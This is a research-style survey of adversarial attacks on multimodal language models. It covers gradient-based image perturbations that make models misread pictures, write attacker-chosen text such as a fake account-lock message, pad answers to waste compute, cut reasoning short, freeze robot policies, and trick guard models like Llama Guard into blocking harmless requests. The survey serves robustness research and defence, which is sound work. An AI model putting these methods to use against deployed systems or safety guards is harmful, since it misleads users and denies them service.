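# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for multimodal language models, and the gap between attacks on vision and attacks on language output

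## How a multimodal model produces an answer, and where an attacker can intervene

A multimodal language model (from here on, a multimodal model) takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. People use them to describe photographs, pull figures from scanned documents and operate software from screenshots. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working as intended when someone deliberately alters its input. A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of altered inputs, or a fixed procedure for making them, with a rule for scoring the model's answers.

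Adversarial attacks are older than multimodal models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early examples to spam filters in 2004. It dates an effective general method to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find small changes that fool a classifier. An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, so attackers tried to make it assign the wrong label. A multimodal model writes free text, so an attacker can try to make it misread the picture, write words the attacker chose, or write far too much. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that research has concentrated on wrong answers and paid much less attention to answers that are slow or take a lot of computation.

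### From a picture to a sequence of vectors

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks, "What animal is this?" In the most common design, the picture passes through a vision encoder, then a connector, then a language model. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives a compact notation for this. The vision encoder $E_v$ turns the image $I$ into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small square of the picture:

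$$V = E_v(I) = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_{N_v}]$$

These vectors usually have the wrong size for the language model, so the connector $f$, often a very small neural network, maps them into the space in which the language model represents words: $Z^v = f(V)$. The mapped vectors are called visual tokens. Software splits the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector $Z^t$ for each. The two lists are joined end to end to form the input $Z = [Z^v, Z^t]$, and the language model then applies the same layers to both.

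Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connector compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token, so a 24-by-24 grid of features becomes 144 tokens. The model also adds features from three intermediate depths of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters the language model at several points.

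The connector is a separate part. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter connector to join Kimi K2.6's vision encoder to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, which had no native vision, leaving the pretrained weights on both sides unchanged. Developers routinely reuse encoders in this way, and many models start from the same few public ones, such as CLIP and SigLIP. An attacker who has studied one of these encoders has therefore learned something about every model that contains it, though further training may have changed a given model's copy.

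Other designs differ in how the image reaches the language model. Some connectors pass on a fixed number of vectors however large the picture is. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) cites 64 for Flamingo, an early model of this type, and 32 for BLIP-2. *Where to Connect?* (2026) distinguishes the plan above from a family that includes Flamingo, whose language model uses cross-attention to look up image information from inside its layers instead of receiving visual tokens in its input sequence. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) also describes native multimodal models, which drop the connector and train vision and language together in one network. These differences matter less to an attacker than what all the designs share, an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the pixels to the probabilities of the next word. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore calculate how a small change in a pixel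 would change those probabilities.

### One token at a time, until the model stops

Before it writes anything, the language model processes the whole input once. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) calls this the prefilling stage. Decoding follows. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by probability), appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

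$$P(y \mid I, T) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, T)$$

Here $T$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens already written. For the dog on the beach, the model might produce "A", then "dog", then a full stop, then the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that stops decoding. If the model doesn't produce that token, decoding continues until it reaches the token limit set by the operator.

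At every step, the model can choose the end-of-sequence token instead of any other token, and the image affects its probability as much as theirs. An attacker might try to delay this token because lowering its probability can make the answer much longer. If the probability were a constant $q$ at each step, the average answer would be $1/q$ tokens long, counting the last. Lowering $q$ from 5% to 0.5% would then increase the average from 20 tokens to 200. Real probabilities are far from constant and rise sharply at the end of a finished sentence.

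Length matters because each token costs a further run of the language model. Servers save work by storing intermediate results for the earlier tokens in what engineers call a key-value cache, so that each run processes only the newest token. It must still consult everything in the cache. With $N$ input tokens and $n$ output tokens, a rough account of the total is

$$C(n) \approx C_{\text{prefill}} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(a + b\,(N+t)\bigr)$$

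where $a$ is the fixed cost of one step and $b$ the small extra cost of each token in the cache. While answers stay fairly short, $a$ and $bN$ dominate and the cost of decoding grows in proportion to $n$. Gu and colleagues accordingly treat generation as linear in the number of steps, and they locate the attacker's leverage in the number of steps, since no single step becomes dramatically dearer.

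An attacker has no such leverage over an ordinary image classifier, because it makes one pass that takes the same amount of computation whatever the picture shows. In a multimodal model, the computation needed to process the input also varies. Qwen3-VL, for example, accepts pictures at their native resolution and produces more visual tokens for larger ones. An operator can calculate the number of visual tokens from the picture's dimensions before running the model, but nobody can calculate the length of the answer in advance, because it depends on probabilities that the model computes as it generates the answer.

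### Perturbations, budgets and gradient search

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an input so that the model produces an output it otherwise would not. The change must be small to pass unnoticed, so researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this limit as $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p = \infty$, the budget caps how much each value can change, so an attacker can alter many pixels slightly. With $p = 0$, it caps the number of values that can change, and those few may change a lot. A very common choice is $p = \infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3%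 of the range. The budget is only a rough proxy for what people notice, because a change of 8 levels is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

The attacker also needs an objective. Let $F(x + \delta)$ be the model's output on the altered image and $L$ a loss, a number that measures how far this output lies from some reference. In an untargeted attack the reference is the correct answer and the attacker makes the loss as large as possible, content with any error. In a targeted attack the reference is an output of the attacker's choosing, and the attacker makes the loss as small as possible:

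$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\bigl(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{true}}\bigr) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\bigl(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\bigr)$$

For a model that writes text, a natural loss is the negative log probability of the reference answer, summed over its tokens. Developers minimise this loss in training by adjusting the weights on fixed data. The attacker adjusts the picture instead, with the weights fixed.

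Projected gradient descent is the standard way to solve such a problem. The attacker starts from the original image $x$, or from a random point within the budget, and runs the model forward to obtain the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which tells for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the helpful direction. Any value that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest point inside it, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. For a targeted attack with $p = \infty$, one round reads

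$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Bigl(x^{(k)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(F(x^{(k)}), y_{\text{target}})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ is the projection back into the permitted range. For an untargeted attack the minus sign becomes a plus and the correct answer replaces the target. Take a colour value of 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient favours a brighter pixel every time, the value climbs to 108 in four rounds. The fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. An earlier technique, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, amounts to a single round with one large step.

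An attacker can define $L$ on the vision encoder's output vectors, the words of the answer, or the probability of the end-of-sequence token without changing the rest of the loop.

### Why attackers favour the image

Gradient search needs an input that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. If the search produces a value of 103.4, the attacker can round it to 103 with almost the same effect. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, and the attacker can adjust all of them in the same round. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one inside the model.

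Text can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can. Token number 4,072 in a vocabulary is no closer in meaning to token 4,071 than to any other, and there is no token between them. An attacker can still compute a gradient for the vector that represents a token, but moving the vector along that gradient will almost never produce the vector of an actual token. Attackers therefore have to search among substitutions, using gradients only to guide which ones they try. Vassilev and colleagues name this discreteness as a main difficulty of attacking language systems, along with the need to preserve the meaning of the text. Text attacks are also harder to conceal, because a reader notices a string of odd characters at the end of a question but can miss a change of a few levels per pixel in an image.

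This advantage is limited because services commonly resize or recompress the images they receive, and either operation can make a finely tuned perturbation ineffective. An attacker can prepare for this by averaging the loss over many random transformations of the image during the search. This technique, called expectation over transformation, requires more computation.

### What the attacker can see

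All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker can do so because they have access to the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They justify this strong assumption on the grounds that it tests a system against the worst case. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can get much of this access by downloading them.

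In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the responses. If a service returns token probabilities with its text, the attacker can change the picture slightly, see whether the probability of interest went up or down, and estimate the gradient from many such queries. The NIST taxonomy calls these attacks score-based. If the service returns only text, the attacker learns only what the answer said and how long it was, and cannot tell a near miss from a complete failure. Studies labeled "black-box" can therefore rest on quite different assumptions. The number of queries also matters, since every query costs money and an unusual volume of them may attract notice.

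A transfer attack avoids most of the queries. The attacker crafts the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then submits the finished image to the real target. Attackers often craft one perturbation against several surrogates at once to make success more likely. Why this works is only partly understood. Several papers cited in the taxonomy observe that separately trained models learn similar boundaries between categories, so a change that crosses a boundary in one model tends to cross it in another. That explanation comes from classifiers, and experiments would have to show whether it extends to a property such as the length of an answer.

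The attacker also doesn't have to be the person asking the question. Someone can place an altered picture on a web page or in a document and wait for another person's assistant to process it. In the taxonomy, this is resource control, as distinct from an ordinary user's query access.

### Integrity and availability

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, sorts attacks on generative systems by whether the attacker wants to violate integrity, disrupt availability, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The last two categories play little part in what follows.

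Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. An altered photograph that leads a model to call a dog a cat is an example. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts timely and consistent access to the system for other users or processes. The taxonomy's diagram for generative AI places "increased computation" under availability, so an attack that lengthens answers belongs there.

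An attack that makes a model's answer too long does not fit the definition of an availability attack perfectly. The definition concerns other users and timely access, and one overlong answer may delay nobody else, though it uses energy and costs money. Gu and colleagues include this energy use and expense in their notion of a latency attack, but they treat it as a separate question when higher resource use inside the model becomes a failure of the service around it. They also point out that an attack on availability can leave the answer correct, often by design. If the model identifies the dog and then writes two thousand unnecessary words about the beach, a test that checks only whether it named the right animal will count the answer as correct.

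## Where attacks on perception end and attacks on output begin

"Attack on vision" and "attack on language" may refer to any of three things: the input that carries the attack, the part of the model where the attacker computes the loss, or the property of the system that fails. An altered photograph always enters a multimodal model through its image input, whether the attacker wants a wrong description, a specific sentence or an overlong answer.

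Gu and colleagues draw part of this distinction for attacks that increase the computation a model uses. They record the delivery channel, which is how the attacker reaches the system, separately from the bottleneck, which is the stage where the extra computation occurs. A crafted prompt, a poisoned document that the model retrieves, tampered training data and damaged weights are different channels, but each can make a language model generate tokens past the natural end of its answer. In BitHydra, one of the attacks in their survey, the attacker suppresses the end-of-sequence token by flipping just one to four bits of the stored weights.

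Most length attacks on models that read images come through the image. Gu and colleagues describe six, and in at least four of them the attacker alters a picture or video frames. In another, the attacker plants a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) in a vision-language model that plans a car's driving, and the trigger is a pattern of reflections in the camera image. Sorting attacks by input would therefore put most length attacks under vision, together with the misclassification attacks that people usually contrast them with, even though the attacker's goal is different.

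The attacker separately chooses where to compute the loss. If the attacker computes it on the vision encoder's output vectors, the search uses neither the language model nor the user's question. If the attacker computes it on the output tokens, the perturbation depends on the prompt the attacker used in the search.

### Three attacks on one photograph

Suppose the user asks for a caption for the earlier photograph of the dog on the beach. Without an attack, the model writes "A dog runs on the beach." If each word is one token, the caption has eight tokens, including the full stop and the end-of-sequence token. Let $x$ be the photograph, $T$ the request, $\delta$ the perturbation and $y^{\circ}$ this normal caption.

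**A misread image.** The attacker makes the normal caption as improbable as the perturbation budget allows:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(y^{\circ} \mid x+\delta,\, T)$$

The model might then write "A cat sleeps on a sofa." This answer also has eight tokens and takes the same computation to produce, so only its content is wrong. A true caption such as "Along the shore runs a dog" would also satisfy the objective, because it departs from the normal caption. An attacker can rule this out by targeting specific wrong content, for instance with feature matching, which moves the encoder's vectors towards those of a cat picture.

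**A string chosen by the attacker.** Let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$ be the sentence "Your account is locked, call this number", followed by the end-of-sequence token. The attacker makes each of its tokens likely, given the ones before it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, T)$$

The model writes the sentence and stops. The sentence doesn't describe the photograph, so it doesn't show whether the model still recognises a dog.

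The attacker could also choose "A cat sleeps on a sofa" as the string, and then the formula and the answer would be equally consistent with the model misreading the image. Further questions can help distinguish a misread image from an attack on the output alone. If the model has mistaken the dog for a cat, it should also say that the animal in the picture meows. If the perturbation has only made one sentence likely after one request, the model may answer other questions about the dog correctly.

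**A correct caption with padding.** Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, lower the average probability of the end-of-sequence token over all $N$ positions of the answer:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{end} \mid y_{<i},\, x+\delta,\, T)$$

In the ideal case for the attacker, the model writes "A dog runs on the beach. The beach has sand, and the sand is pale, and the pale sand..." and continues for 400 extra tokens. The answer grows from 8 tokens to 408, an amplification factor of 51.

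Real length attacks are usually less clean than this, because nothing in the formula preserves the opening caption. Gao and colleagues also add two terms that make the model less certain of each token and its internal states more varied, because a model that keeps repeating its usual words tends to stop at its usual place. They report that the resulting long answers contain hallucinated content. An attacker can keep the answer correct, at least for code, but has to add a term for that purpose. Gu and colleagues do this in DrainCode, an attack on code-writing models that made outputs 3 to 10 times longer while 95% to 99% of the code still passed its tests.

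### Semantic misleading and image hijacking

*Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing attacks into two categories, semantic misleading, which makes a model misinterpret the picture, and image hijacking, in which the attacker tries to control the individual tokens of the answer. The dog captioned as a cat is semantic misleading, and the sentence about a locked account is image hijacking. The padded caption fits neither category, because the model has interpreted the picture correctly and the attacker doesn't care which tokens follow as long as there are many of them.

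Li and colleagues also link each aim to a component. They write that semantic misleading typically targets the vision encoder and that hijacking often uses end-to-end optimisation, which means a loss on the final output. Attackers can depart from these tendencies. In *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Luo and Yuan (2025) lengthen answers by altering the image with a loss that involves no output tokens. They first use reinforcement learning to search for a text prompt that makes the language model write at great length. They then perturb the image until the vectors that the model computes from it resemble those of the prompt.

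Li and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that, for any target response, some set of image vectors would make the language model write it. This would explain why an attacker can manipulate the output through the encoder. If the assumption holds, an attacker could in principle restate any attack on the output as an attack on the encoder's vectors, and we could infer little about the attacker's goal from where they computed the loss.

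Their own attack also shows that an attacker can control a model's output while the model still encodes what the picture contains. They looked for a single perturbation that works on many pictures and produces a different sentence for each kind of scene, such as one driving command at an intersection and another at a roundabout. With full access to a Qwen model, they obtained the intended sentence 93% of the time with two targets and 66% with five. In LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, they examined the internal features of perturbed pictures from five categories. The perturbation had moved all of these features far from those of clean pictures, but pictures of the same category still clustered together, apart from the others. The attack depended on this remaining category information, because without it the perturbation could not have triggered the right sentence for each scene.

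### Cases near the line

Suppose an altered photograph makes the model see a crowded market instead of an empty beach. A market takes more words to describe, so the answer is both wrong and longer, although the attacker optimised only for the error. Gu and colleagues cite a similar side effect in multi-exit BERT, a text classifier that can stop at an early layer once it is confident. Three standard attacks designed to make it misclassify text also slowed it down. Conversely, DeepSloth, an attack that keeps image classifiers from stopping early, reduced their accuracy by 75% to 99% when the attacker had full access. Both findings concern classifiers, which do extra work by running more layers. They make it plausible that errors and extra length often occur together in multimodal models, but they don't establish how often a misread picture leads to a longer caption.

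An attacker can also shorten the output in order to make it wrong. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, studied models that receive a multiple-choice question about a picture with an instruction to write at least three sentences of reasoning before they answer. Their stated goal was a wrong answer. They found that the reasoning gave the models some protection, so they designed an attack to remove it. The attacker maximises

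$$-\mathrm{CE}(y,\, y_{\text{template}}) + \mathrm{CE}(a,\, a_{\text{normal}})$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch. The first term brings the whole output $y$ closer to the bare template "The answer is" followed by the end-of-sequence token. The second moves the chosen letter $a$ away from the letter that the model picks for the clean image.

Wang and colleagues tested this with full access to the models, on questions the models had answered correctly with reasoning. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense about a picture, LLaVA's accuracy fell to 36% when they attacked only the answer letter and to 12% when they also cut off the reasoning. For the dog on the beach, the model would skip its three sentences of reasoning and write only that the answer is B, a cat. The attacker wants the end-of-sequence token to appear early, unlike in a length attack, which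 delays it.

This experiment also makes it harder to tell what the model perceived. When Wang and colleagues successfully attacked only the letter, the written reasoning also changed in 98% of cases for LLaVA and 84% for OpenFlamingo. In one example, the reasoning described a panda with black patches around its eyes as a monkey wearing sunglasses. Such reasoning suggests that the model misread the picture, although a model can also justify an answer it reached in some other way. When the attack removes the reasoning, only a wrong letter is left, which could result from a misreading or from the attack changing that token directly.

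### Denial of service without extra tokens

Many services use a separate guard model to label each request safe or unsafe before the main model receives it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures so that guard models would label them unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker posts these pictures on social media or image-sharing sites, and other people use them without knowing they were altered. Someone who uploads an altered photograph of a dog and asks for a brighter sky would be told that the request violates a policy on violent crime. Shi and colleagues call this a logical denial of service because the attacker exploits the safety decision rather than using up computing capacity. The main model never runs on a blocked request, so the service generates fewer tokens than usual.

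The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, and this affects where to compute the loss. Shi and colleagues combine the two options:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(\text{unsafe} \mid x+\delta,\, T) + \lambda L_{\text{features}}$$

The first term concerns the guard's output. The second shrinks as the encoder's vectors for the altered picture approach those of a collection of unsafe pictures, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Tests on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, compared this combined method with an earlier one that uses only the output, both with a budget of 16/255. Attack success rate here means the share of harmless pictures that the guard labels unsafe. When realistic requests not used in the search replaced the original prompts, the earlier method's rate fell from 96.5% to 68.7%, and the combined method's fell from 98.9% to 82.8%. Optimising the encoder's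 vectors as well seems to make an attack less dependent on the user's exact words.

Across four guard models, the combined method succeeded on 76% to 86% of realistic requests at that budget. All of these figures come from attacks with full access to the guard. Pictures made for one guard model fooled another less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences between the vision encoders. An attacker would therefore need to know which guard a service uses and have its weights.

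The guard has in effect misread the picture. Even with no text attached, Llama Guard 3 Vision labeled 75% to 78% of the altered pictures unsafe. This is an integrity failure in the guard, like the dog misread as a cat. It is also an availability failure in the service that contains the guard, because the service refuses the person who wanted a brighter sky.

A robot can stop working in a similar way. Vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction, and they produce tokens that stand for movements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, made such models emit a token that results in no movement. In two of the three models they tested, this was the end-of-sequence token, which closes the series of actions, and in the third it was a special "do nothing" token. The attacker again doesn't control the instruction, so the search alternates between two steps:

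$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{p} \; \max_{p' \in \mathrm{Syn}(p)} \; -\log P(\text{freeze} \mid x+\delta,\, p')$$

The inner step replaces words in each sample instruction $p$ with synonyms, such as "weighing machine" for "scale", to find versions $p'$ that make freezing less likely. The outer step adjusts the image until the model freezes even when given those versions.

Wang and colleagues report that, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, an average of 76.2% of altered images caused consistent paralysis. This success rate ranged from 59.8% for $\pi_0$ to 95.4% for OpenVLA. On OpenVLA, it was 17.0% when they optimised the image for a single instruction and 92.0% when they optimised it for 20 instructions without the synonym step, so most of the gain on that model came from the variety of instructions. They had full access to the models and ran all tests in simulation.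 They argue that a frozen robot suits an attacker better than one that moves wrongly, because the camera stays still and the perturbation keeps working. A person may also mistake the stillness for standby or a finished task.

The same objective, applied to the dog photograph, would make the end-of-sequence token the most likely first token and leave the caption empty. The length attack lowers that token's probability throughout the answer, whereas this attack raises it at the start. The objective also matches the formula for forcing a chosen string, here one token long. Gu and colleagues classify FreezeVLA as denial of action rather than as a latency attack, because the study reports a robot that doesn't act but no increase in computation. They reserve the latency category for studies that measure or optimise computation, response time, energy or missed deadlines.

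### Definitions

From here on, we name attacks by the attacker's aim. In a perception attack, the attacker tries to make the model misread its input. Researchers can't observe a misreading directly, so they look for a wrong answer about what the input contains. In an output attack, the attacker tries to control a property of the generated text. It is a targeted-text attack if the attacker wants a particular string, and a length attack if the attacker wants a longer answer that takes more time, energy or money to produce. The input channel, the component on which the attacker computes the loss, and the property that fails are separate facts about an attack.

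| Case | Where the attacker computes the loss | What fails | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog captioned as a cat | Encoder vectors or output tokens | Correctness | Perception attack |
| Sentence about a locked account | Usually output tokens | Control of the wording | Targeted-text attack |
| Caption with 400 needless tokens | End-of-sequence probability, or image vectors | Time, energy and cost | Length attack |
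| Beach described at length as a market | Encoder vectors or output tokens | Correctness, with extra cost as a side effect | Perception attack |
| Reasoning cut short | Output tokens | Correctness | Perception attack |
| Harmless picture blocked | Encoder vectors and the guard's output | The guard's correctness, and so access to the service | Perception attack on the guard |
| Frozen robot | Action tokens | The robot's ability to act | Targeted-text attack with a one-token string |

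The division into perception and output attacks doesn't fit three of these cases well. An attacker who cuts reasoning short wants a wrong answer, as in a perception attack, but gets it by controlling the form of the output. For the blocked picture and the frozen robot, the label omits the most important consequence, that a person or a machine loses a working service. Both are availability failures, but an operator can't prevent either with a token limit, because the guard can refuse a request in a few tokens and the robot's model can stop the robot with one.

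## Attacks that make the answer wrong

An attacker who wants a wrong answer must decide how much of the model to include in the gradient search. In a feature attack, the attacker computes the loss on the vision encoder's output vectors and never runs the language model. In an end-to-end attack, the attacker computes the loss on the words of the answer and carries the gradient back through the language model and the connector to the encoder, and from there to the pixels. In the notation used earlier, with $V$ for the encoder's vectors and $Z^v$ for the visual tokens, the end-to-end gradient is a product:

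$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z^v}\cdot\frac{\partial Z^v}{\partial V}\cdot\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}$$

A feature attack needs only the last factor and the derivative of a loss defined directly on $V$. Either method can make a model call a dog a cat. An end-to-end attack gives the attacker more control over the wording of the output, while a feature attack takes less compute and depends on fewer parts of the target model.

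### Moving the encoder's vectors

Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe a photograph of a tank as an ambulance. The attacker passes a picture of an ambulance through the encoder once and stores its vectors, then adjusts the tank photograph until its vectors come close to the stored ones. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measure the remaining mismatch by mean squared error:

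$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{d}\,\bigl\| E_v(x+\delta) - E_v(x_{\text{target}}) \bigr\|_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the vectors. The search ran for 50 rounds, each with the usual forward pass, backward pass, small step and clipping to the budget.

If any error will do, the attacker needs no second picture and pushes the vectors away from where they started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{d}\,\bigl\| E_v(x+\delta) - E_v(x) \bigr\|_2^2$$

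This search can't begin at the original photograph. The distance there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Zini and colleagues therefore first add a tiny amount of random noise.

Attacking only the encoder can take much less computation than attacking the whole model. In the four open models they attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. They note that one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has the same encoder as a much smaller version, so an attacker can prepare images for the large model without the hardware to run it.

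The experiment used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and paired each at random with another that served as the target image. A targeted attack might therefore have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Each model described the altered photograph in one sentence. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, acted as the judge, comparing descriptions without seeing any pictures. A targeted attack succeeded if the judge found that the model's description fitted the target image, and an untargeted attack succeeded if the judge found that it no longer matched the description of the original photograph.

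| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted success, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Targeted success, $\epsilon = 0.20$ | Untargeted success, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

These budgets are fractions of the full colour range. The smallest, 0.05, allows a change of almost 13 levels out of 255, well above the common limit of 8, and the largest allows 51. Zini and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but that is hard to accept for a change of 51 levels.

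The gap between the targeted and untargeted columns is expected, because almost any large movement of the vectors spoils the description, but only a small region of the vector space corresponds to a bedside lamp. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but the attack's success rate on this model didn't rise when they quadrupled the budget. Every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so a perfect search could only do better with the larger budget. The flat rate suggests that their search was failing for some other reason, perhaps because 50 rounds were too few. We can't infer from it that no effective perturbation exists.

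### Working back from the words

In an end-to-end attack, the loss is the negative log probability of a reference answer, as in the earlier examples of the misread dog and the locked account. The attacker raises this loss for the correct answer or lowers it for a string of their own. Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein did both in 2023, in early work on OpenFlamingo and similar models, and other researchers still use their procedure to test defences. Each round takes far more computation than in a feature attack because the gradient has to pass through billions of additional parameters, but the attacker can specify the exact words of the answer.

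Making a model output exact words can be difficult even with full access to the model. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary projected gradient descent on LLaVA, but failed to make it write their chosen sentences. They attribute the failure to small errors accumulating over a long chain of dependent probabilities, and to the projection step, which interrupts the gradient whenever a pixel reaches the limit of the perturbation budget.

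Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack differs from the ordinary method in two ways. They replace the fixed-size step with Adam, an optimiser that averages the gradient over recent rounds and scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. They also get rid of the projection by searching over a new variable $z$ instead of the pixel value itself:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z}$$

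For a colour value of 100 and a budget of 8 levels, the limits are 92 and 108. At $z = 0$ the value stays at 100, and at $z = 2$ it is about 106. However large $z$ becomes, the value never passes 108, so the attacker doesn't have to clip it, which would cut off the gradient. Li and colleagues made one perturbation produce different sentences for different scenes. They also found that their loss stopped improving when they searched directly over pixel values, so they changed variables too.

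Wang and colleagues tested four open models with full access to each. They combined five prompts, ten pictures and ten target strings for 500 cases per model. One target string was the full name of a machine learning conference. GPT-4o judged whether each output met the criterion. The success rate averaged about 90%, ranging from 78% for one prompt on two of the models to 100% for another prompt on LLaVA. The rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error, so the figures for individual models are less reliable than the overall result.

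Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found independent support for that overall picture in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They ran 10,000 rounds of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, using 25 photographs and three target captions, such as "Please Reset Your Password". On LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder, the success rate approached 100%, even at 4/255. Projected gradient descent can therefore produce exact strings if the attacker searches long enough and chooses the steps well. The earlier failure seems to come from how Wang and colleagues ran the search, and their changes may mainly make it faster.

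A success rate also means little without the rate for unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues report this comparison for hijacking, in which an altered image is meant to divert the model from the user's task to another. With no perturbation, the judge already counted between 24% and 81% of cases as successes, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. A perturbation budget of 8/255 raised the rates to between 74% and 99%. For Phi3 on one pair, the attack raised the rate only from 81% to 97%.

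They also try to prove that images are a weaker point than text by deriving a smaller certified radius for images than for synonym substitutions. A certified radius is the distance within which a mathematical guarantee rules out any change in the output. The true safe distance may be far larger than either radius, so a smaller radius doesn't prove that images are weaker, and the success rates are better evidence.

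The results also cast doubt on the apparent robustness of the Phi family. Zini and colleagues' feature attack made Phi-3.5-Vision describe a chosen picture only about 2% of the time, while Wang and colleagues made Phi3 write a chosen string in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the prompt. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the versions and success criteria differ, but it does show that researchers should test a model with several kinds of attack before calling it robust.

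### Why an altered image may fail on another model

Most attackers don't have the weights of the model they want to fool. In 2023, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues proposed AttackVLM for this situation, using public models such as CLIP and BLIP to craft altered images and then submitting them to other multimodal models. Researchers have since tried transferring such images to commercial services, including Google's Bard in 2023 and, with M-Attack, newer models in 2025. Success rates on open models don't reliably predict success rates on these services, because an outsider usually doesn't know which encoder a company uses or how it processes an image before the model receives it.

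A feature attack has an advantage here because the attacker needs only a surrogate with a similar encoder and can ignore the language model and the user's question. But the attacker cannot control the wording of the answer. Vectors that resemble those of an ambulance picture could lead one language model to write "an ambulance" and another to write "an emergency vehicle parked on a street", both of which describe the target correctly.

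An end-to-end attacker can choose the sentence, but every token of it depends on the weights and the prompt used in the search. If the altered image gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 95% on the surrogate model, the whole sentence has a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If each token's probability falls to 60% on another model, the sentence's probability falls to 0.6%. An attacker who only wants an error doesn't need a specific sequence of tokens, because thousands of different wrong answers count as success.

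Malik and colleagues measured how well these easier, untargeted end-to-end attacks carry over between models. They built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different vision encoders, then attacked each one and gave the altered pictures to the rest. They scored captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones written by people and can exceed 100 for good captions. At 8/255, pictures crafted on the standard CLIP version reduced that version's score from 126 to 2. The same pictures reduced the score of a version with FARE, a hardened copy of CLIP, only from 118 to 114, so sharing a language model gave the attacker almost no help.

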